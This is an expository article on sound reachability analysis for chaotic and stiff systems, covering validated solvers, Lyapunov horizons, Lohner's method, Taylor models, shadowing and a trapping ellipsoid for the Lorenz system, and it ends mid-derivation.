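# Chaos, stiffness and long time horizons in sound reachability analysis

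## Sound reachability, chaos and stiffness: the basic notions

Reachability analysis is a family of methods in control theory and computer science for finding every state a dynamical system can reach. It is usually used to check safety. Given a model of a machine or a natural process, a set $X_0$ of allowed starting states, a set $X_u$ of forbidden states and a time limit $T$, the problem is to determine whether any trajectory can start in $X_0$ and enter $X_u$ before $T$. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, poses the problem this way and gives the example of an automatic insulin pump, where the forbidden states are those with blood glucose above 260 mg/dl and the time limit is 24 hours.

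The check is hard for chaotic systems because their possible states spread apart exponentially, and for stiff systems because the computation must take very small time steps. A long time horizon makes both problems worse.

Sound reachability analysis is relevant to AI because some safety proposals, known as guaranteed-safe AI, call for a proof that a system's actions will have acceptable effects. Such a proof has to be about a mathematical model of the world. If that model includes weather, markets or crowds, the proof has to cover their behavior over the whole period in which the harm could occur.

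### Reachable sets and enclosures

Take a model $x' = f(x, w)$, where $x$ is the state and $w$ is a disturbance that may vary over time within a fixed set $W$. Write $\xi(t, x_0, w)$ for the state at time $t$ after a start at $x_0$. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the reachable set at time $t$ as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_t(X_0) = \{\, \xi(t, x_0, w) : x_0 \in X_0,\ w(s) \in W \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}$$

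and the reachable set over an interval as the union of these sets over all times in the interval. A safety proof needs the interval version, because a trajectory can cross a forbidden region between two sampled instants and be outside it at both.

In general, nobody can compute this set exactly. For most classes of system, no algorithm is guaranteed to decide in finitely many steps whether a trajectory can reach a given state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a result of Asarin, Maler and Pnueli that this is true even of three-variable systems whose state moves at a constant velocity inside each of several regions. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set that provably contains the reachable set and is usually somewhat larger.

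If an enclosure misses the forbidden states, so does every trajectory. If it touches them, the system may be unsafe, or the enclosure may just be too wide. For one setting of the insulin pump's controller, the tool Flow* produced an enclosure that stays under 260 mg/dl for the full 24 hours. For another setting it could not prove the bound, but that setting may still be safe.

A method is sound if it never leaves out a possible behaviour of the model. A sound tool must therefore account for every rounding error in its own arithmetic, since these errors could make it miss behaviours. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026) compares six current verification tools on shared test problems. One of them, DynIbex, bounds both floating-point rounding errors and the error from truncating an infinite series.

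Soundness is relative to the model, and the model may be wrong. Althoff and colleagues describe a check for this, reachset conformance, which tests whether the model's reachable sets cover all recorded behaviours of the real system. The recorded behaviours are only a sample, so a model can pass the check and still fail to cover other behaviours of the real system.

### Why a million simulations do not settle the question

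Simulation is the standard industrial practice and is good at finding faults, but it cannot rule them out. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a small system with three continuous variables and four modes of operation. Of 5,000 simulations from random starts, only six ever enter the second mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

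If one random run in a billion fails, there is still about a 90% chance that 100 million runs will all succeed, so that many successful runs do little to rule out such a failure. The verification question is whether any allowed starting state leads to failure, however unlikely a random draw is to select it, so the answer doesn't depend on probabilities.

The individual runs are also slightly wrong. The CAPD library offers both rigorous and non-rigorous computation. *CAPD::DynSys* (2020) notes that the non-rigorous routines, which are fast and use ordinary double-precision arithmetic, are prone to rounding errors, cancellation of significant digits and the inaccuracy of the numerical method. Sometimes the output is far from any solution. The equation $x' = x^2$ with $x(0) = 1$ has the solution $1/(1-t)$, which goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1, but Euler's method with a step of 0.1 gives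 6.13 at $t = 1$ and continues past that point.

A validated solver rules out this kind of error. An ordinary solver returns an approximation, whereas Nedialkov's *VNODE-LP* describes a program that first tries to prove that a unique solution exists and then computes bounds that contain it. *Validated solutions of initial value problems for ordinary differential equations*, a survey by Nedialkov, Jackson and Corliss, lists the proof and the bounds as the two advantages over standard methods, provided the solver returns a result.

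In *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, Zhang and Yap (2025) write that, to their knowledge, earlier validated solvers were correct whenever they halted but had no proof that they would halt. Their own algorithm is proven to halt, provided that solutions exist from every allowed start. It also meets any accuracy the user demands, though it may have to shrink the starting set.

### One step of a validated solver

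Validated solvers advance in time steps, each with two phases. *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods* (Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, 2016) gives formulas for both. Suppose the equation is $x' = f(x)$, the step has length $h$, and the state at time $t_j$ lies somewhere in a box $[x_j]$ (an interval for each variable).

The first phase looks for a rough enclosure: a box $[r]$ that contains every trajectory during the whole step. The solver guesses a box and tests whether

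$$[x_j] + [0,h] \cdot f([r]) \subseteq [r].$$

This test checks that a point starting anywhere in $[x_j]$ and moving for up to time $h$ at any velocity that occurs in $[r]$ never leaves $[r]$. If the test succeeds, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the solution exists throughout the step, is unique and stays in $[r]$. If it fails, the solver tries a bigger box or a shorter step.

The second phase computes a much tighter box for the end of the step. It expands the solution as a Taylor series in time and bounds the part it cuts off. In the notation of Zhang and Yap,

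$$x(t_j + h) \in \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} h^i f^{[i]}([x_j]) + h^k f^{[k]}([r]),$$

where $f^{[i]}$ is the $i$-th time derivative of the solution divided by $i!$, written as a function of the state. So $f^{[0]}(x) = x$ and $f^{[1]} = f$, and software can generate the higher ones automatically. The rough enclosure enters only through the last term. That is why it can be rough: as *Rigorous numerics for a singular perturbation problem* (2019) remarks, the last term stays negligible at high order even when the box inside it is very coarse.

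In the example $x' = x$ with $[x_j] = [1, 1.01]$ and $h = 0.1$, the guess $[r] = [0.9, 1.2]$ passes the test because it contains $[1, 1.01] + [0, 0.1]\cdot[0.9, 1.2] = [1, 1.13]$. The interval $[1, 1.13]$ can then serve as the rough enclosure. All time derivatives of the solution equal $x$, so with $k = 2$ the enclosure at the end of the step has lower end $1 + 0.1 + 0.005 = 1.105$ and upper end $1.01 + 0.101 + 0.005 \times 1.13 = 1.11665$. The true reachable set is $[1.10517, 1.11622]$ to five decimals, so the enclosure is too wide by about 0.0006. One more term in the series reduces the excess to about 0.00002.

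A computer stores only finitely many digits, so the solver also rounds outward at each operation, taking lower ends down and upper ends up. To four decimals, the box above becomes $[1.1050, 1.1167]$, which the solver uses as $[x_{j+1}]$ in the next step.

Implementations differ in the order of these steps. According to Geretti and colleagues, JuliaReach first computes a Taylor series without a guarantee, then validates it by adding a remainder and testing it much as described above. If the test fails, the program enlarges the remainder or shortens the step.

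### Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov time

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If $\delta(t)$ is the distance between two trajectories that start extremely close together, then

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{|\delta(t)|}{|\delta(0)|},$$

with the starting distance taken to zero first. For $x' = x$ the distance between any two solutions is $\delta(0)e^t$, so $\lambda = 1$. The Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$, the time in which a small distance grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$; a factor of ten takes about 2.3 Lyapunov times. Published estimates range from 5 million years for the Solar System, through 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion, to a few minutes for some oscillating chemical reactions.

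The usual sign of chaos is a positive largest Lyapunov exponent on a bounded set, where trajectories keep separating and folding back. The equation $x' = x$ also has a positive exponent, but it isn't chaotic because its trajectories separate only by going to infinity. In a chaotic system, the separation tends to widen an enclosure until it is about as wide as the region the system stays in. The enclosure is still correct at that point, but it no longer shows where in that region the system is.

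A proof can't use $\lambda$ directly, since it is an average over infinite time and a proof needs a bound that holds now, for every state in the box. The logarithmic norm provides one. If $\mu$ is an upper bound on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian of $f$ (its matrix of partial derivatives) over a region, then two trajectories inside that region satisfy

$$\|x(t) - y(t)\| \le \|x(0) - y(0)\|\, e^{\mu t}.$$

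In one dimension, $\mu$ is the largest slope of $f$. Unlike a matrix norm, it can be negative, in which case trajectories approach each other. Zhang and Yap call a region where the bound on $\mu$ is negative a contraction zone, and use these zones to narrow the boxes over time.

### Stiffness

A system is stiff when it combines a fast-decaying process with a slow one, and the fast process still limits the step size long after it has died out. For example, a solution of $x' = -1000(x - \cos t)$ from a typical initial value reaches a curve very close to $\cos t$ within about 0.01 time units, and then follows it. Points 0.1 apart would be enough to plot that curve.

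Euler's method, $x_{n+1} = x_n + h f(t_n, x_n)$, multiplies any deviation from the curve by $1 - 1000h$ at every step. At $h = 0.01$ the factor is $-9$, and a deviation of one billionth grows to about 3.5 in ten steps. To keep deviations from growing, $h$ must not exceed 0.002, so one period of the cosine takes more than 3,000 steps.

Implicit methods avoid this problem by evaluating $f$ at the end of the step instead of the beginning. The implicit Euler method divides deviations by $1 + 1000h$, so it is stable for any step size. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot note that only implicit methods in the Runge-Kutta family can have this property, and that they require solving a system of nonlinear equations at every step.

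A validated solver, however, needs more than an implicit formula in the second phase, because the rough enclosure also limits the step size. In the stiff example, $f([r])$ is at least 1000 times as wide as $[r]$, so the test $[x_j] + [0,h]\cdot f([r]) \subseteq [r]$ can succeed only for $h$ below 0.001, whatever the second phase does. It therefore matters that Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot use an implicit scheme in the first phase as well, where solvers based on Taylor series had used one only in the second. Stiff problems still take many steps. On Robertson's chemical reaction, the stiff test problem in the 2026 comparison, the tools that step through time needed between 10,000 and 320,000 steps.

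The true reachable set in the stiff example shrinks as $e^{-1000t}$. Stiffness on its own mostly increases the computation needed for a proof, whereas chaos limits what there is to prove. A system can be both stiff and chaotic.

### Where the width of an enclosure comes from

Some of the width of an enclosure comes from real divergence. If trajectories separate, the reachable set grows, and no solver can make a sound enclosure narrower than the set it encloses. Only a smaller starting set or a new measurement along the way can reduce this part of the width.

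Careless interval arithmetic adds further growth, even for $x' = -x$, where all solutions approach each other. An Euler step of 0.1 from $[1, 1.01]$ computes $[1, 1.01] - 0.1\cdot[1, 1.01] = [0.899, 0.910]$, which is wider than the starting box because the arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated. Writing the step as $0.9\cdot[1, 1.01]$ avoids this growth here.

In two or more dimensions, the wrapping effect also enlarges enclosures. If a system only rotates the plane, a square turned through a small angle $\theta$ no longer fits its original axis-aligned box, and the smallest such box around it has sides longer by a factor of $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$. If the box is refitted at every step, then over one full turn it grows by a factor that approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ as the steps get shorter, although the true set returns exactly to where it began. Shortening the steps,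 the usual way to reduce numerical error, therefore does not help.

Althoff and colleagues describe the same wrapping problem for linear systems whenever a tool simplifies its sets at each step. They also show that reordering the computation avoids it when the coefficients are constant. For nonlinear systems, the main remedy is the Taylor model, a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that bounds the error. The polynomial can turn and bend with the true set, and *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) credits the approach with avoiding wrapping to very high order.

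The true divergence of trajectories then amplifies any error the method has added. An error of $10^{-16}$, roughly the rounding error of double precision near 1, reaches size 1 after about 37 Lyapunov times. Computing with more digits can extend this time, but using better set shapes cannot.

Disturbances are the remaining source of width in the reachable set. For $x' = -x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, the half-width approaches 0.1 no matter how precisely the initial state is known. For $x' = x + w$, it grows like $0.1(e^t - 1)$ even from a single point. This width is part of the true reachable set, as is the width caused by diverging trajectories, so a solver that removed it would be unsound.

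The reachable set also depends on whether the disturbance can vary in time. An oscillator $x'' = -x + w$ that starts at rest at zero never moves further than $2\varepsilon$ from zero if $w$ is an unknown constant of size at most $\varepsilon$. If $w$ can switch sign in time with the motion, each half-swing can reach $2\varepsilon$ further than the last, so the displacement can grow without limit. Geretti and colleagues report that JuliaReach does not support time-varying disturbances and uses unknown constants instead. A proof that relies on this substitution is valid, but only for constant disturbances.

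### The certifiable horizon

The certifiable horizon is the longest time for which an enclosure stays narrow enough to settle the safety question asked. For a system whose widths grow at the rate $\lambda$, from a starting width $\delta$, and a question that tolerates a width of $\Delta$, it is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this gives 11.5 time units. Knowing the initial state a million times more precisely extends it to 25.3. Because the dependence on precision is logarithmic, each further digit adds only a fixed amount of time.

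The formula applies to questions about where the state is, but many safety questions are of a different kind. In the earlier example $x' = x$ with a start in $[1, 1.01]$, even a perfect solver can enclose $x$ to within a width of 0.1 for only 2.3 time units. Yet it can prove that $x$ stays positive for all time, despite the same exponential growth, because the half-line $x > 0$ is an invariant set, meaning that no trajectory inside it ever leaves. In the insulin pump example, a milder case, the enclosure that failed to establish a ceiling of 260 mg/dl would have established any ceiling above its own highest point.

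A finite horizon is often sufficient. Chen and Sankaranarayanan observe that some failures are known to happen early if they happen at all, and that uncertain parameters that change over time can make a model invalid over an infinite horizon.

The horizon a particular tool reaches on a given model is a lower bound on what is achievable, because a better solver might get further. The reachable set determines the upper bound, because once it is too wide to settle the question, every sound enclosure, which must contain it, is also too wide.

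## One trajectory of the Lorenz system: how far ahead it can be enclosed

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations that have become the standard example of chaos:

$$x' = \sigma(y - x), \qquad y' = rx - y - xz, \qquad z' = xy - bz,$$

with $\sigma = 10$, $r = 28$ and $b = 8/3$. He meant them as a simple model of air heated from below. The variable $x$ describes how fast the air turns over, and $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences within it. A trajectory circles one of two unstable resting points, $(6\sqrt2, 6\sqrt2, 27)$ and $(-6\sqrt2, -6\sqrt2, 27)$, in loops of roughly 0.7 time units each, and then crosses over to the other. The number of loops before each crossing looks random, although the equations contain no randomness.

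The Lorenz system has no disturbances or uncertain parameters, and it isn't stiff in any way that matters here. Any limit on what can be proved about it must therefore come from chaos or from the method of computation.

### From the exponent to a horizon

Qin and Liao (2023) report in *A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos* that errors in this system grow at an average rate of about 0.91 per time unit, which is also its largest Lyapunov exponent. Some tables list 2.16 for the Lorenz system, but that value is for the parameters 16, 45.92 and 4, and it is measured in doublings per time unit instead of factors of $e$.

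With this rate, the horizon formula, which gives the time at which an initial error $\delta$ reaches the tolerated error $\Delta$, becomes

$$T = \frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{0.91}.$$

| Initial error | $T$ for tolerance 0.1 | $T$ for tolerance 1 | $T$ for tolerance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 5.1 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 12.7 | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| $10^{-16}$ | 38.0 | 40.5 | 43.0 |

Each further correct digit in the initial state extends the horizon by $\ln 10/0.91 \approx 2.5$ time units, or three to four loops. Making the tolerance ten times larger adds the same amount. The two equilibria are 24 apart, so a tolerance of 10 is about right for telling which one the trajectory is circling.

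The formula agrees well with numerical experiments. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation* (Liao and Wang, 2013) reports three very precise simulations whose starting values of $z$ differed by $10^{-20}$. The runs agreed until about $t = 51$, and the formula gives 50.6 for a tolerance of 1. The paper also cites a comparison of 29 standard numerical methods, which agreed with one another until about $t = 17$ in single precision and $t = 35$ in double precision, compared with about 18 and 40 from the formula.

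Still, the formula relies on an average rate, so it is only a forecast of how far a proof might get.

### Worst-case bounds and measured growth

The textbook bound that does hold for every trajectory is

$$\|e(T)\| \le C\, e^{LT} \varepsilon,$$

where $e(T)$ is the error at time $T$, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the errors made along the way, $C$ is a constant and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly the right-hand side of the equations can differ between two nearby points. Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the Computability of the Lorenz System*, put $L$ at about 33. Even with errors of only $10^{-16}$, the bound gives out near $T = 1.1$, after less than two loops. Yet any standard solver, as they point out, is accurate up to about $T = 25$.

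The bound is weak because it assumes that errors always grow in the worst direction and at the highest rate found anywhere. The actual rate varies a lot from place to place. The logarithmic norm, which bounds this rate more tightly than $L$ does, is about 14 at the origin and $-1$ at $(0, 0, 38)$, where nearby trajectories approach each other. But a solver that used 14 everywhere would still reach only about $T = 2.6$.

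Kehlet and Logg measure how errors grow along a computed trajectory instead of assuming the worst case. They solve a second, linear equation backwards in time along the trajectory. Its solution at time $t$ gives how much an error made at $t$ has grown by the end of the run, and adding up these amounts over the whole run gives what they call a stability factor. For a run of length $T$ starting at $(1, 0, 0)$, the factor grows on average like $10^{0.388T}$, though it shrinks over some stretches. At $T = 1000$ it is about $2 \times 10^{388}$. The exponent 0.388 is close to the horizon formula's $0.91/\ln 10 \approx 0.40$.

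Using the average rate, they get a horizon of about 40 for the 16 digits of double precision and about 1,050 for 420 digits. With the actual stability factor, the horizon for 16 digits becomes about 50. *Long-Time Computability of the Lorenz System*, a longer version of the work by Kehlet and Logg, gives the same figure as its main result. The extra ten time units are due to luck with this trajectory. Errors grew by a factor of about $10^{16}$ in the first 50 time units, whereas the average rate would have produced a factor of more than $10^{19}$.

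Lorenz's computer kept six digits, so by the same estimate he could follow his trajectory for about 25 time units. The solutions in his 1963 paper run to $t = 60$, so for more than half of that time they don't follow the true trajectory from his starting point.

Shrinking the step size $h$ eventually increases the total error, because more steps mean more rounding errors. Kehlet and Logg (2015) prove in *A posteriori error analysis of round-off errors in the numerical solution* that if the rounding errors have random signs, their combined effect grows as $1/\sqrt{h}$ when $h$ shrinks. If they all have the same sign, it grows as $1/h$. Any given number of digits therefore has a best step size, and going past the horizon it allows requires more digits. A sound solver is at a slight disadvantage to an ordinary one because its bounds can't rely on rounding errors cancelling.

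### Ten thousand time units

With enough digits, the horizon can become very long. Liao and Wang computed a trajectory of the Lorenz system up to $t = 10{,}000$. They used 4,180-digit numbers and a Taylor series of order 3,500 for each step of 0.01, and the run took 220.9 hours on 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer.

The computation needed a high-order method as well as many digits. The error of a fourth-order method shrinks only as $h^4$. Even a horizon of 1,000 requires errors near $10^{-400}$, so $h$ would have to be about $10^{-100}$, and no computer could take that many steps. Liao and Wang cite an estimate that the standard fourth-order method would take more than $10^{160}$ years.

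Qin and Liao later sped up the computation by dropping digits along the way. If an initial error of $10^{-4000}$ has grown to $10^{-2000}$ by the halfway point, storing digits beyond the 2,000th no longer improves the result. On one supercomputer this cut the time from 96.8 hours to 37.2, and the result matched Liao and Wang's trajectory to at least 20 digits throughout.

Liao and Wang call their trajectory mathematically reliable because a second run, with order 3,600 and 4,515 digits, reproduced it. This agreement is strong evidence, since the system amplifies errors by a factor of about $10^{4000}$ over the run, and two runs with significantly different errors would have drifted apart long before the end.

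The agreement bounds only the distance between two approximations, whereas an enclosure bounds the distance to the true solution, so the agreement isn't a proof. A mistake in a formula or in the program would affect both runs. Liao and Wang define the reliable time of a run as the earliest time at which any more accurate run departs from it, but they compared theirs with only one of the infinitely many more accurate runs. Kehlet and Logg, whose runs of order 198 and 200 agree up to $t = 1025$, state that the agreement alone doesn't prove their solution accurate. They also use their stability factors to support its accuracy, but the resulting error model contains constants fitted to experiments and treats rounding errors as random.

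A proof would require repeating the computation in interval arithmetic and bounding the truncation error of each Taylor series. This is possible in principle, since libraries such as CAPD offer intervals of arbitrary precision.

A more serious restriction is that all these runs start from a single, exactly specified point. Liao and Wang doubt that such a start has physical meaning. They calculate that thermal motion alone makes the average temperature of a cube of air 10 km on a side fluctuate by about one part in $10^{19}$. By the horizon formula, an uncertainty of that size limits the horizon to about 48 time units, however many digits the computer keeps. The weather, discussed later, has even stricter limits.

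### Validated solvers on the same equations

A safety question usually concerns a whole set of starting states. In *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*, Makino and Berz tested two validated solvers on the Lorenz system from a box of half-width 0.01 around the point $(15, 15, 36)$. AWA, a widely used program by Rudolf Lohner, broke down around $t = 1.5$. Their own Taylor model program, COSY-VI, easily passed $t = 5$.

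According to the horizon formula, an error of 0.01 grows to 1 at $t = 5.1$. Makino and Berz report how long the integration ran, but not how wide the enclosure became. By the end, even a perfect enclosure would probably have been too wide to answer most questions about position. So COSY-VI came close to the limit set by the system, while AWA stopped far short of it.

A validated solver gets further when it starts from a single point. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis*, Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn (2016) ran CAPD in double precision from exactly $(15, 15, 36)$, with $b = 2.5$ instead of $8/3$. The enclosure blew up after 25 time units.

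That is well below the 40 time units that the formula gives for an error of $10^{-16}$. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, so a coordinate near 36 has a rounding error of several times $10^{-15}$, which accounts for only about four time units of the gap. The rest presumably comes from worst-case rounding at every step and from width that the solver adds.

### The wrapping effect

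The simplest validated solvers fit a new box, with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, at every step, so they are fully subject to the wrapping effect. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives the example of a square turned by 45 degrees, where the smallest such box around it has twice its area.

The corners of the new box contain states that no trajectory from the original square can reach. The solver cannot distinguish these states from reachable ones, so it must propagate them too. Each further turn of 45 degrees doubles the area again. After eight turns, the true square is back where it began, but the solver's box has 256 times its area.

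Refitting upright boxes widens an enclosure of the Lorenz system quickly because its trajectories circle so fast. Near the two resting points, the equations turn a small set at about 10.2 radians per time unit, or once every 0.62 time units. If the motion were a plain rotation at that speed, refitting at very short steps would widen a box by a factor of about $e^{10.2t}$. Nearby trajectories diverge by a factor of only about $e^{0.91t}$, so almost all of the widening would come from the upright boxes. On this rough estimate, a box of half-width 0.01 would reach half-width 1 in less than one turn, and an error of $10^{-16}$ would do so before $t = 4$.

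### Lohner's method

Lohner's remedy is to let the axes of the box turn with the system. CAPD uses a version of it in which, as *CAPD::DynSys* describes, the stored set has the form

$$\hat{x} + C r_0 + Q q.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a point near the middle of the set, and $r_0$ is the starting box, shifted to be centred at zero. The matrix $C$ describes how the system has stretched and turned the starting box so far. The box $q$ contains all errors the computation has added, and the columns of $Q$, which are nearly perpendicular, give the directions of its sides.

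Let $A$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of the state after one step with respect to the state before it. In outline, the solver then makes three updates:

1. It moves $\hat{x}$ forward with a Taylor series.
2. It replaces $C$ by $AC$. The starting box $r_0$ stays as it is, so the solver never has to refit it.
3. It splits the product $AQ$ into $Q'R$, where $Q'$ has columns at right angles and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal (a QR factorization). $Q'$ becomes the new set of directions, and a box around $Rq$, plus the errors of the current step, becomes the new $q$.

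If the system only rotates, $A$ is a rotation. Then $Q' = AQ$ and $R$ is the identity matrix, so the error box turns with the system and doesn't grow. In the example of the square, eight turns of 45 degrees give back the original square.

Using $AQ$ as the new directions, without refitting, works badly in a chaotic system. The system stretches one direction more than the others, so the columns of the matrix gradually line up with it and the set becomes long and thin. Expressing a new error that points across the set then takes enormous coefficients, because the directions are almost parallel. Keeping the directions at right angles prevents this but adds a little wrapping.

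The improvement over cruder bounds is large in practice. The first version of CAPD used logarithmic norms, and its developers describe it as slow and inefficient compared with the Lohner-type algorithms they introduced around 2000.

The method's main weakness is that a matrix can stretch and turn a box but cannot bend it. Suppose one step sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$, and the set before the step is a square of half-width $w$ around the origin. The true image is a curved strip, and a straight-sided set needs an extra height of $w^2$ to cover it. For $w = 10^{-10}$ the excess is $10^{-20}$, smaller than the rounding errors. For $w = 0.01$ it is one percent of the half-width, and for $w = 1$ it equals the half-width.

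The products $xz$ and $xy$ in the Lorenz equations bend sets in a similar way. A wider enclosure needs a larger allowance for bending, which widens it further. This would explain why AWA failed so early on the box of half-width 0.01, while CAPD, which uses the same kind of set but started from a single point, reached time 25. CAPD's set stayed tiny, and so hardly bent, for most of the run.

Makino and Berz's other test supports this explanation. The Volterra equations describe the populations of a predator and its prey, which rise and fall in regular cycles without chaos. From a box of half-width 0.05, COSY-VI completed a cycle with a total error of about $10^{-10}$. AWA couldn't complete the cycle, although it used about the same computing time. These equations have no exponential divergence, so divergence can't explain AWA's failure.

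### Taylor models

Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with a small error interval, can represent such bending because the polynomial contains higher powers of the starting state as well as linear terms. The polynomial $(x, y + x^2)$ describes the curved strip above exactly, with no error interval.

To advance in time, Makino and Berz rewrite the differential equation as

$$x(t) = x_0 + \int_0^t f(x(s))\, ds.$$

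Inserting an approximate polynomial $P$ on the right gives a better one on the left, and after enough repetitions the terms up to the chosen order stop changing. The solver then looks for an interval $I$ such that inserting $P + I$ on the right gives a result inside $P + I$. When it finds one, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that, for every starting point in the box, the true solution exists and lies in $P + I$.

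All of this requires Taylor model arithmetic. To multiply two models, the solver multiplies their polynomials symbolically, keeps the powers up to the chosen order and moves a bound on the rest into the interval. In an example from Neher and colleagues, second-order models of $e^x$ and $\cos x$ for $|x| \le \ln 2$ have the polynomials $1 + x + x^2/2$ and $1 - x^2/2$. The quadratic terms of the product cancel, which leaves $1 + x$ and the interval $[-0.295, 0.485]$. The interval is large because the order is low and the domain is wide. In general, it shrinks as $w^{n+1}$ for order $n$ and half-width $w$, so at $w = 0.01$ each further order makes it about a hundred times smaller.

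The polynomial avoids wrapping, but the interval is still an axis-aligned box, and Bünger (2017) notes in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* that wrapping may make it grow strongly over many steps. Makino and Berz therefore go too far when they conclude that, because the polynomial never needs refitting, the method has no wrapping effect.

Solvers have two main ways to control this growth, both described by Makino and Berz in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*. Preconditioning can, among other options, apply Lohner's turning axes to the Taylor model. Shrink wrapping removes the interval and compensates by multiplying the polynomial by a factor slightly above 1, typically about $1 + 10^{-7}$ in their computation of an asteroid's orbit.

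Bünger showed with counterexamples that the theorem meant to justify shrink wrapping is false. Its proof assumed that multiplying a set around zero by a factor above 1 moves its edge outward along every axis, which is true for boxes but not for bent sets. In one counterexample, the original set contains the point $(1, 0.25)$. The doubled set misses this point, because its second coordinate reaches only 0.14 where the first coordinate is 1. Bünger repaired the method by enlarging the box of inputs to the polynomial instead of its output, and proved the new version correct. An enclosure computed with the old version may well be right, but the proof behind it has a gap. Whether a result is validated therefore depends on the theorems behind the program as well as its arithmetic.

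Taylor models also need a lot of memory in larger systems. For three variables, COSY needs 135 numbers to store the dependence on the initial conditions up to third order, about as many as the 144 that AWA needs for its linear description. For 20 variables, COSY needs 6,578 numbers and AWA needs 756.

### The growth that remains

No method can remove the true divergence of trajectories. Two trajectories that start 0.02 apart, at opposite faces of Makino and Berz's box, are typically 1 apart after a little over four time units, so a sound enclosure must be at least that wide. The growth stops only at the edge of a bounded region that trajectories never leave, and such a region can be used in a different kind of proof.

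Splitting the starting box into smaller ones helps to some extent, because each piece bends less and a simple solver can follow it for longer. But the pieces together still have to cover the true reachable set, and cutting the half-width by a factor of ten takes 1,000 boxes in three dimensions.

Extra digits don't help either when the initial set is a box. They reduce rounding errors, which at $10^{-16}$ are already negligible next to a half-width of 0.01. On this box, a solver with 420 digits would have practically the same horizon as one with 16. Extra digits extend the horizon only when rounding is the largest source of error, as it was in the CAPD run from a single point.

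### Shadowing

According to a well-known argument, simulations of chaotic systems are more trustworthy than their errors suggest. A computed trajectory soon leaves the true trajectory that has the same starting point, but it may stay close for much longer to another true trajectory that starts at a slightly different point. Mathematicians say that this second true trajectory shadows the computed one.

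A simple example is a system that doubles its state at every step. A computer adds a rounding error $e_n$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ each time, so it computes

$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n + e_n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-16}$, the error after 60 steps can exceed 100. Now consider the sequence

$$y_n = x_n + \frac{e_n}{2} + \frac{e_{n+1}}{4} + \frac{e_{n+2}}{8} + \dots$$

Doubling $y_n$ gives exactly $y_{n+1}$, so this is a true trajectory. It stays within $\varepsilon$ of the computed one because $\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1$. The shadowing trajectory's starting point $y_0$ depends on all the later rounding errors, so in effect it is chosen afterwards to fit the computation.

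The shadowing lemma extends this to uniformly hyperbolic systems, which roughly means systems that at every point stretch some directions and shrink the others at rates bounded away from zero. Liao and Wang object that hardly any nonlinear system meets this condition, and that for some chaotic systems a true trajectory stays near the computed one only for a short time. The Lorenz system is not uniformly hyperbolic, but shadowing has still produced long solutions of it. Kehlet and Logg remark that the initial data for these solutions are unknown.

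Shadowing can show that a system is unsafe, but the unknown start of the true trajectory is a problem for proving safety. If a computed trajectory starts well inside the set of allowed states and goes deep into the forbidden set, and a true trajectory provably stays within a small distance of it, then the true trajectory also starts in an allowed state and enters the forbidden set. If a million computed trajectories all avoid the forbidden set, and a true trajectory shadows each of them, this establishes that a million starts are safe, each close to a chosen start. It doesn't establish that any of the chosen starts is safe, since the true trajectory from a chosen start may end up somewhere else, and it doesn't show that the starts in between are safe.

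## The Lorenz attractor: bounds that hold for all time

In ordinary double precision, a solver's computed Lorenz trajectory stops matching the true one after a few dozen time units, but the true trajectory stays bounded. In simulations, typical trajectories settle onto the same butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor, where $z$ stays between 0 and about 50. We can prove that the state remains in some bounded region for all time without following any trajectory, by showing that trajectories can cross the region's edge only inwards.

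### A trapping ellipsoid

The standard proof uses a weighted squared distance from the point $(0, 0, 2r)$:

$$V = r x^2 + \sigma y^2 + \sigma (z - 2r)^2.$$

*Rigorously proven chaos in chemical kinetics* (2024) sets out the calculation. Inserting the Lorenz equations into the chain rule gives the rate at which $V$ changes along a trajectory:

$$V' = 2\sigma\,[\, r x(y - x) + y(rx - y - xz) + (z - 2r)(xy - bz) \,].$$

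The two terms in $xyz$ cancel, and so do the terms in $xy$. Completing the square in $z$ then leaves

$$V' = -2\sigma\,[\, r x^2 + y^2 + b(z - r)^2 - b r^2 \,].$$

The bracket is positive everywhere outside an ellipsoid $D$, which for the usual parameters is

$$28x^2 + y^2 + \tfrac{8}{3}(z - 28)^2 \le 2090.7.$$

So $V$ falls along every trajectory outside $D$. A trajectory may still leave $D$, because $V$ is not constant on its surface. The trap is the smallest set of the form $V \le c$ that contains all of $D$, and $c$ is therefore the largest value of $V$ on $D$. That value occurs on the surface, where solving for $y^2$ and inserting it into $V$ gives

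$$V = 10\,[\,2090.7 - \tfrac{8}{3}(z - 28)^2 + (z - 56)^2\,] - 252x^2.$$
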